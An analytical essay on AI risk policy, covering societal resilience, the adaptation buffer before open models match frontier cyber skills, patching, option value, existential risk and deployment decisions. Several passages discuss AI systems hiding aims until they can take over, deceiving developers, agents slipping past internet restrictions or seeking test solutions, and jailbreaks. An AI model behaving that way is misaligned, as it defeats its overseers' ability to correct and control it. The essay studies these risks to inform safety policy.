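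Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harms from AI. Their examples come from older dangers, and many measures designed for AI are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. The evidence is much better for offline backups than for teaching the public to recognise fake videos. A backup restores files whether a person or an AI agent destroyed them, so past experience with backups should carry over well. Teaching people to spot fakes is less certain to help, because the fakes keep improving.

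Preparedness is uneven. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries, in which confidence that a country could handle a cyberattack on critical infrastructure varied widely by region. Weakness in one service can also undermine the resilience of another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

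Spending on resilience is small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI in 2024 was $33.9 billion, roughly 6,000 times as much. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support. These figures leave out ordinary spending on cybersecurity and public health, much of which also protects people against AI-assisted attacks. Still, Bengio and colleagues give a good reason to expect too little investment. Whoever pays for a measure receives only a small part of its benefits, which are spread across society.

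### Measuring a country's resilience

A government that wants to spend more on resilience needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose using indicators, which are measurable figures that stand in for things nobody can measure directly. They sort them into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services or a shortage of hospital beds.
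- Coping capacity covers whatever can respond straight after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists or requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

They applied the framework to Australia, looking at cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its health emergency stockpiles also seemed to need improvement.

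The cyber indicators conflicted. A United Nations agency puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The second figure is probably more useful to a planner because it measures what those bodies had done. Some of the other indicators are weak. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of software developers on the website GitHub as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most developers are not security specialists.

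They didn't calculate an overall score, because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough and no comparable figures for other countries. I think this was sensible, because a high score can mislead. Several of their health figures come from the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then lost more people per head to Covid-19 than many countries ranked below them.

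Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could also use the framework to decide how strict their safeguards should be in each country. This would work for harms that stay local. But a hacker in a well-prepared country can attack a hospital in a poorly prepared one, so a developer also has to consider where the victims might be.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for such preparation an adaptation buffer. It starts when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and ends when the capability becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

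The buffer exists because the first model to reach a given level of capability is expensive to build, but later ones get cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner therefore thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability from attackers forever would become steadily more invasive and less effective. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although it is helped by how hard enriched uranium is to get.

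Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and forecasters can warn of a capability before it arrives. If a capability takes six months to spread and forecasters predict it three months ahead, defenders have nine months to prepare. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this danger had already begun.

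The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Three other sources cover only cyber skills: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and an estimate by Lyptus Research that The Decoder reports.

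| What the researchers compared | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| General ability, May 2026 | Epoch AI | about 4 months |
| Cyber skills, 2026 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | about 5.7 months |
| Cyber skills, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's figures don't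 show this narrowing, and the two groups use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the buffer is shrinking.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use when they arrive. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The average lag between closed and open models is a poor guide to how long open models will take to match an unusually large advance. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, catching up between March and June 2027. Counting the same lag from Mythos Preview's appearance would give a date between August and November 2026. AISI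 warns that its measured lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. Attackers could also shorten the buffer by stealing a closed model or getting around its safeguards.

### Whether defenders can patch in time

Several months may not be long enough to fix a software flaw everywhere, because somebody has to find the flaw and write a patch, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

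If organisations kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, about 22% would still be open after four months and 7% after seven. If finding the flaws and writing the patches took the first two months, those figures would rise to about 47% and 15%. The real figures may well be higher, because the last machines to get a patch are often ones that nobody looks after, and some industrial equipment can't be updated without stopping a factory.

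Patches can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a researchers' test, but it means the time available to protect users from a particular flaw can be much shorter than the adaptation buffer. Software makers can respond by sending out fixes as soon as they publish them, though Cloudflare's outages show the risk of sending changes out too quickly.

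### Giving defenders the first look

Defenders can make better use of the buffer if they get a powerful model before anyone else does. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. These organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

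Mozilla reported that a single release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. But when Anthropic announced the programme, it said more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had discovered were still unpatched. That share should have fallen since then, but it suggests the model could find flaws far faster than people could fix them.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public can use the model, but it refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group has access to its full cyber functions. More people benefit than if the model were withheld from the public, but the public version has to withstand jailbreaks.

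The Firefox fixes are good evidence that early access improves software, but much weaker evidence that it prevents attacks, because nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws criminals would have found and used. Bengio and colleagues cite a more direct case, in which Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. They warn that tools for finding flaws also help attackers, so a defensive project can increase the danger.

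### Who gets protected, and at what cost

Early access goes mainly to large organisations, most of them American. Smaller ones benefit indirectly, for example when a furniture shop's staff update Firefox. But nobody has used Mythos Preview to check the program that a local programmer wrote for the shop ten years ago, or the ageing system that runs a small town's water supply. Giving everyone access would solve this problem but also end the head start. A developer could instead offer to scan small organisations' software and send them the results, without giving them access to the model.

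Someone also has to choose who goes first, and if governments make that choice, the criteria need to be public. Lawfare criticised the US government's review of new models, arguing that an arbitrary process with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. It suggested that approval might depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

Some defences also cost far more than the attacks they stop. If 2,000 water utilities each need $20,000 of security work, the total is $40 million, while an attacker might spend $1,000 on a single working exploit. The defence is still worth buying if it would prevent a 30% chance of $200 million in damage, which is an expected loss of $60 million. But because the attack is cheap, more people can afford to try it, and they can try again after the utilities have spent their money. A small utility may also be unable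 to afford $20,000 even when the work is clearly worthwhile for the country, which is a good argument for public funding.

Biological defences are harder because many of them take more than a few months to put in place. Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time, yet the first Western authorisations came in December 2020, about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Most of the world waited longer for doses. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so the buffer for biology could be longer than four to seven months. It would have to be much longer to leave time for a new vaccine.

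Toner suggests starting with measures that don't depend on knowing which pathogen will appear, such as stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Gandhi and colleagues found that Australian law did not require such screening before a sale. A government could introduce a requirement fairly quickly, although a determined buyer could still order from a country without one.

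## Where learning from failure is not good enough

Covid-19 vaccines came too late for many people, but they still saved millions of lives because most people were alive to receive them. Resilience works only if enough survives a failure for people to learn from it and repair the damage, and some failures destroy too much for that.

### What trial and error requires

Trial and error works when failures are:

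- visible, so that people notice them and can find the cause;
- survivable, so that somebody is left to try again;
- repairable, so that the damage doesn't stay forever;
- slower than the response, so that people can act before the damage is complete.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) collects cases from engineering and war that show what happens without these conditions. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. If so, the failure was developing for months and nobody on Earth could see it.

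NASA's Viking 1 lander shows how a failure can become unrepairable. In 1982, after six years of operation on Mars, engineers sent the lander a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An AI agent that damaged the system its operators use to shut it down would put them in a similar position.

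France lost to Germany in 1940 partly because it couldn't respond in time. Its generals expected the German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to move troops there. The Germans got through before France could stop them. War games had suggested this might happen, but by the time it did, it was too late for France to use the lesson.

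Gamblers call the problem of survival "ruin". Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and stakes everything on each bet, with a 90% chance of doubling it. After 20 bets the average result is about $12.7 million, but the chance of winning all 20 is only 12%, and in every other case the gambler has nothing. The average is high because the few winners have $105 million each, so it is a poor guide for someone who has only one life savings to bet.

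### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* how irreversibility changes a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley, and it will know more next year about what the valley is worth. If it waits, it can use what it learns to decide whether to build, whereas it can't get the valley back once the dam is built. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

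A developer can do the same calculation for an AI system. Suppose that the system has a 0.9 probability of being sound, and that releasing a sound system yields 10 units. A test reduces the developer's return by 3 units and shows whether the system is sound. The developer won't release the system if it fails.

| If the system is unsound, releasing it costs | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
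| 20, recoverable | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |
| 200, irreversible | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |

The developer should release the system now and fix it if it turns out to be unsound, unless the failure would be irreversible, in which case it should wait for the test. The test is worth running whenever one tenth of the loss is more than 3, so the break-even loss is 30. Irreversibility matters in this example because nobody can withdraw the system to stop the loss at 20.

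Michael Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's result depends on assuming that information arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. AI developers often say they learn most from people using their systems, and if that is true, waiting would teach them little.

Suppose the test never rejects a sound system but catches only half of the unsound ones. Testing first and releasing whatever passes is then worth 9 − (0.05 × 200) − 3 = −4, so the developer would do better to keep the system off the market, which is worth 0. This plan at least breaks even only if the test catches at least 70% of unsound systems. A small trial with real users might provide better information, but it would help only if any failure during the trial were small and repairable.

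Caution can have irreversible effects too. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the harms it prevents may be irreversible. If a hospital waits a year to adopt a diagnostic system that turns out to be sound, some patients the system could have saved will have died. Option value is a reason to prefer the choice that keeps more options open, which isn't always the slower one.

### Risks that leave nobody to learn

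The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He separates endurable disasters, such as a recession in one country, from terminal ones, such as the genocide of a people, from which the victims can't recover. Existential disasters are terminal and affect everyone.

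Bostrom argues that people learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and wars by trial and error, because these have happened many times and left survivors. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster in this way. He concludes that people will have to use foresight rather than wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it.

This follows almost from the definition, so it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell anyone which risks are existential. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to decide based on what they know. The bomb's designers were able to check by calculation before the test because they had a good theory of the physics.

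A more recent case is mirror life, organisms whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. According to Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?*, immune systems and predators might not recognise a mirror microbe, so it could spread with no natural enemies. Nobody has built one, and doing so would probably take at least a decade, but scientists are already trying to halt the work. Mirror life is easier to avoid in advance than dangerous AI because researchers can say exactly what they shouldn't build, whereas nobody yet knows which AI model would be the first one too dangerous to try.

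### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply Bostrom's reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the argument in its clearest form:

1. Developers can safely experiment on an AI only before it is capable of killing them.
2. The AI that most needs to be safe is one that is capable of this.
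3. Every safe experiment therefore takes place under different conditions from those that matter.
4. To get from one set of conditions to the other, developers need a theory of how the AI's mind will change, and they can't fully test that theory beforehand.

Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as pretend dictator of your town. He may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job. Developers could similarly try to trick a weak AI into believing it has a chance to seize power, but an AI they can fool is different from one they can't.

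Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says they do not mean that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing, though critics often read them that way. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, he says, but its founders get only one chance to keep the company from failing. For superintelligence, the outcome depends on whether developers learn enough from the weaker systems that come first.

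Some critics are more hopeful about learning from failure. In remarks quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) through ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Another participant thinks the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. That seems right, though nobody has measured how much carries over.

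Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the critical attempt to the first moment, if there ever is one, when AIs could take over if they tried. In some of his cases one AI could do this alone, while in others several would have to cooperate. People can therefore work on limiting AIs' power as well as on shaping their goals. They would avoid the critical attempt entirely if they could keep every AI, and every group of AIs likely to cooperate, below the level of power needed to take over.

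What people can learn also depends on the kind of failure. If an AI cheats on its tasks or behaves erratically, people can see the problem while they can still fix it, but they get only one chance with an AI that hides its aims until it can seize power. A weak AI with hidden aims might also give itself away. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to come along later. People may come to regard the agent attacks of 2026 as early warnings, though those agents were apparently looking for the solutions to a test. But a failed attempt by a weak AI wouldn't show how an AI with a 95% chance of success would behave.

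Yudkowsky and Soares are right that anyone who builds such a system will have to move from tested conditions to untested ones. It is much less clear how dangerous that step would be. A review in Lawfare names three questions that their book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The space probes show that careful engineers can fail at a first attempt, though Viking 1 succeeded, landing on Mars and working for six years. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA understood its probes far better than anyone understands AI, and he is probably right about that.

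### The case for resilience over restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they want governments to invest in resilience instead of restricting who can have powerful models.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will give an AI important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power, and that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard such deception as an engineering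 problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, better AI also helps to detect deception, and defences outside the system would still be in place if it got past its developers' checks.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Bostrom would count both the asteroid and misalignment as real risks until somebody rules them out. Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting a probability on misalignment at all, because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base it on. Experts' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. On this view, the 0.9 in the option value example would be a guess, and a developer could get almost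 any answer by changing it.

The two sides disagree on facts that evidence could at least partly settle:

- Does good behaviour in low-stakes work predict good behaviour when an AI could seize power?
- Will methods for detecting deception improve faster than deception does?
- Will AI go on spreading slowly enough for people to correct mistakes? *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects so far don't show that later ones will be gradual.

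The paperclip robot is weak evidence on the first of these questions, because early tests would expose a clumsy system but not a deceptive one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends much more on detection.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If they all agreed that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, someone who counts all the people who might ever live would consider that risk intolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to concentrate power, and they hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

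They divide resilience policies into four groups. They expect three of these, which include early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, to help whatever happens with AI. The fourth includes open model releases and competition between regulators, which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously while getting better prepared to change course.

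For open releases, option value counts against this recommendation, because a government can lift a restriction but nobody can recall open weights. The United States, for example, eventually rolled back its controls on encryption software, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also warn that governments often keep the powers they gain, noting that terrorism with dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. This is a fair warning, but repealing a law is still easier than deleting every copy of a published model.

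In that essay they accept that limits on access might help in the short run. A government could therefore delay open releases to lengthen the adaptation buffer, and so follow much of both sides' advice for a few months. The two sides would still disagree about what to do afterwards, and Yudkowsky and Soares would want AI companies to stop long before that point.

### Would it be better to fail early?

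If failure is certain and gets worse with time, preventing the early failures might be a mistake. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, 2024) compares AI to a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling, so she would die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones.

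The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. Cappelen and colleagues count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

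Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and AI's capacity for harm doubles every year. Safety work that delays the failure by three years would then raise the death toll to 80,000. This argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues dispute the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They say that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it requires precision, which destruction doesn't. They also expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, so that danger will sometimes be ahead even if safety usually is.

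If the chance of failure never drops below some fixed level, such as 0.1% a year, failure is indeed certain in the long run. But if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ever failing is less than 2%. The chance has to fall quickly. If it shrinks from 1% to a half, a third and then a quarter of 1%, and so on, the yearly chances add up without limit and failure is still certain eventually. Safety can also be worthwhile before it reaches that standard. In the example, a 10% chance of 80,000 deaths means 8,000 expected deaths, which is better than 10,000 for certain. The break-even chance is 12.5%.

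Mitigation, the paper's word for harm limitation, is an attempt to keep failures from getting worse as AI gets more powerful. If isolated networks, stockpiles and backups cut the deaths from any failure by 90%, the later failure would kill 8,000 people instead of 80,000. Cappelen and colleagues have "no quarrel" with ordinary mitigation such as antiviral drugs, but they doubt that it would help much in a final catastrophe, because it relies on the same fallible people and can't bring back the dead.

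They also argue that mitigation may make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average harm if each year of delay adds more harm than the last. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year five does 25 units of harm. A failure that is equally likely in year two or year eight does an average of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. The arithmetic is correct, but they give no good reason to think that a stockpile of masks would spread failures out in this way.

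The paper concedes that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because they help the climber get higher but she can also grab them as she falls. Many of the limits that security engineers use are more like handles than chalk. For example, a $100 limit on refunds reduces the harm from each successful attack, however capable the agent becomes.

Some safety work may increase the harm a failure could do. For example, training can make an AI reliable enough to sell for riskier jobs, much as chalk helps a climber go higher without protecting against a fall. A pause in training, or a rule that a company must secure its systems before it builds a stronger model, instead slows the development of more powerful AI.

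The people the paper calls holists say that we should look at everything that happens, not just the first failure. Some of them think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. Others say that a larger first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply with a climbing analogy, in which chalk that makes one climb worse makes every climb worse.

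They discuss another kind of holism using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village, and you obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be far bigger. They agree, but answer that AI may be different, because the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

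The argument's main weakness is that it needs a small disaster to change what people do afterwards. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers would still have their models and their knowledge after a disaster. Unless the disaster made them change course, they would soon face the larger failure too. In that case, safety work that prevented the first disaster would have saved 10,000 lives with no downside. Cappelen and colleagues call it somewhat naive to hope that a large failure would end all climbing, and it is hard to see why a small one would be more likely to.

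Their argument is still a good reason to ask whether each safety measure reduces the harm from a failure or mainly lets a developer build something more dangerous.

### Risk compensation

Safety measures can also lead people to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation that researchers have studied mostly in road traffic. Cappelen and colleagues mention a version of this in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes dangerous sooner.

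In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully. He found that safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because a rise in pedestrian deaths offset the fall in deaths among car occupants. In Munich in the 1980s, researchers compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers drove more aggressively.

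Later evidence on seat belts was more reassuring. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater seat belt use had reduced road deaths in the United States, and found no significant sign that it endangered people outside the car. People evidently respond to some safety measures by taking more risks, but not to others. James Hedlund, who reviewed the research in 2000, thought this response was more likely if people noticed the measure, felt its effect, had a reason to take more risks and were free to act differently.

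AI companies often meet all these conditions. They know what safeguards they have, they earn more when agents do more, and they can usually decide for themselves how much access to give an agent. Suppose a new monitor halves the harm from each failure. If the company responds by giving its agents 50% more work, the expected harm falls by only a quarter. If it triples the work, the expected harm rises by half.

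The extra work also brings extra benefits, so some risk compensation is reasonable. A driver with better brakes may sensibly drive faster to arrive sooner. Compensation becomes a problem when other people bear the risk, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, or when the safeguard is weaker than the company believes. Nobody seems to have good measurements of risk compensation among AI developers, and the mixed results from road-safety research don't support a confident guess about its size.

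### The normalization of deviance

An organisation can also become less careful without deciding to take more risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas in, and the design did not allow for the gas to damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the gas damaged one. Engineers studied the problem and decided that the seal still had enough safety margin, so flights continued. As more damaged seals came back from successful flights, the engineers came to expect damage that had once surprised them. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold, but their managers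 overruled them.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Each decision looked reasonable when they compared it with the one before, and nobody compared the latest damage with the original design.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate of about 12% per flight, so it was poor evidence that damaged seals were safe.

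Resilience limits the harm that failures do, which makes it easier to mistake a record of harmless failures for evidence of safety. Suppose an AI agent gets past a restriction on its internet access, and staff stop it before it does any harm. They investigate thoroughly the first time. By the tenth time, they may regard it as routine and treat their record of stopping it as a reason to let the next run continue. A developer can guard against this by counting every breach of a restriction as a failure, whether or not it did any harm, and by requiring someone outside the project to approve any change to the restrictions.

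An organization may keep treating warning signs as routine even after a disaster. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

With an existential risk, people would not get even one disaster to learn from. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* imagines two civilizations, one that deflects asteroids and one that does nothing about them. The one that does nothing will have a perfect safety record for as long as it exists.

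## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Before releasing an AI system, a developer has to judge whether people could repair its failures and learn from them. If they could, the developer can usually release the system with limits. If they couldn't, monitoring and a quick rollback won't be enough. Seven questions help to separate these cases:

1. What is the worst credible harm? A harm is credible if somebody who knows the system can describe each step from the failure to the damage.
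2. Can anyone undo it?
3. What caps it, apart from the model's own good behaviour?
4. How soon would someone notice the failure?
5. Can the developer withdraw the system?
6. Who bears the loss?
7. What do people lose by waiting?

The order matters because a company knows fairly well what a month's delay costs in sales, while its estimate of the harm is often a guess. A company that starts with the cost of delay will be tempted to guess low. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A spokesperson said OpenAI takes security concerns seriously but needs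 to move faster.

### Which answers should block a release

A developer should block a release if the worst credible harm is catastrophic, nobody could undo it, and nothing outside the model caps it. A low failure rate in tests isn't enough to lift this block. Showing that a failure happens in fewer than one in 10 million uses would take about 30 million trials with no failures, by the rule of three. The developer can lift the block by adding a cap that works or by showing that the model isn't capable of the harm.

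A developer should also hold back a system that it couldn't withdraw after release if the system could cause serious and lasting harm. A published model that identifies birdsong can't be recalled either, but this hardly matters because the model is unlikely to do serious harm.

Slow detection usually only narrows a release. The developer can start with fewer users, shorter tasks or fewer tools until its monitoring improves.

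A developer's willingness to take a risk does little to justify deployment if strangers would bear the loss. The developer can exclude the uses that endanger them, or have someone outside the company approve the release. Insurance would help victims afterwards, but it wouldn't make them any safer. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves risk transfer, such as insurance, out of its definition of mitigation.

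The downsides of waiting can justify taking a recoverable risk, but they should rarely lift a block on release, because the developer can still release the system later. The difficult exception is when delay would itself cause deaths, as in the earlier example of a hospital waiting for a diagnostic system, and the developer has to compare two irreversible harms. If no combination of limits makes the residual risk tolerable, the NCSC's advice is that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

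### One model, two releases

Suppose a developer can release a model in two ways. It could run the model on its own servers as an email agent that asks the user before writing to a new recipient and can't spend more than $100 a day per user, or it could publish the weights.

In both cases, suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody finds a reliable way past the model's safeguards. These are the other (invented) figures:

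| | Hosted email agent | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per day after a failure | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Days until the damage stops | 3 | 730 |
| Loss per failure | $60,000 | $365 million |
| Expected loss from failures in the first year | $72,000 | about $262 million |
| Benefit of the release | $6 million | $100 million |

The hosted agent can fail more than once, because the developer repairs it and puts it back into service. With a 10% chance of failure each month, the developer should expect an average of 1.2 failures a year, at a total cost of $72,000. The published model can fail only once, because nobody can end the failure. The chance that it fails within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, and the damage continues for two years, until defenders have closed the weaknesses that the model helps criminals exploit.

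Hosting the model is clearly worthwhile and publishing its weights clearly isn't, even though the failure rate is the same. A failure does about 6,000 times as much damage with published weights, because losing the limits on the agent multiplies the daily damage by 25 and losing any way to withdraw the model makes the damage last about 243 times as long.

Better safeguards could in principle make publishing the weights break even, if they cut the monthly chance of failure to about 2.6%. But users can remove safeguards from published weights, so assuming the same 10% chance for both releases favored publication.

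The best argument for publishing is that an equally capable open model may already be available. Criminals would then use that model anyway, and the new release might add only a tenth of the damage in the table. The expected loss would be about $26 million, well below the benefit. This is a good reason to worry less about publishing old models, but it doesn't apply to the first publisher, whose release causes most of the damage.

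The hosted agent's limits also protect against only some harms. If the model could tell someone how to start a pandemic, a $100 spending limit wouldn't help, because one email could contain the whole answer. The developer would then have to block both releases until it had a reliable way to keep such answers from leaving its servers.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins with questions much like the first two. It covers capabilities that could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it focuses on harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied. When a model reaches the "High" level of such a capability, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during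 development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. No one has defined "sufficiently" numerically. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations using conventional risk management decide at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable and later compare their results with that standard. OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in advance, but leaves much of the judgment about acceptable risk until it has a finished model and a commercial incentive to release it.

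The framework relies mainly on prevention. OpenAI also limits harm by restricting access to the most dangerous functions, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. However, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

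The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December.

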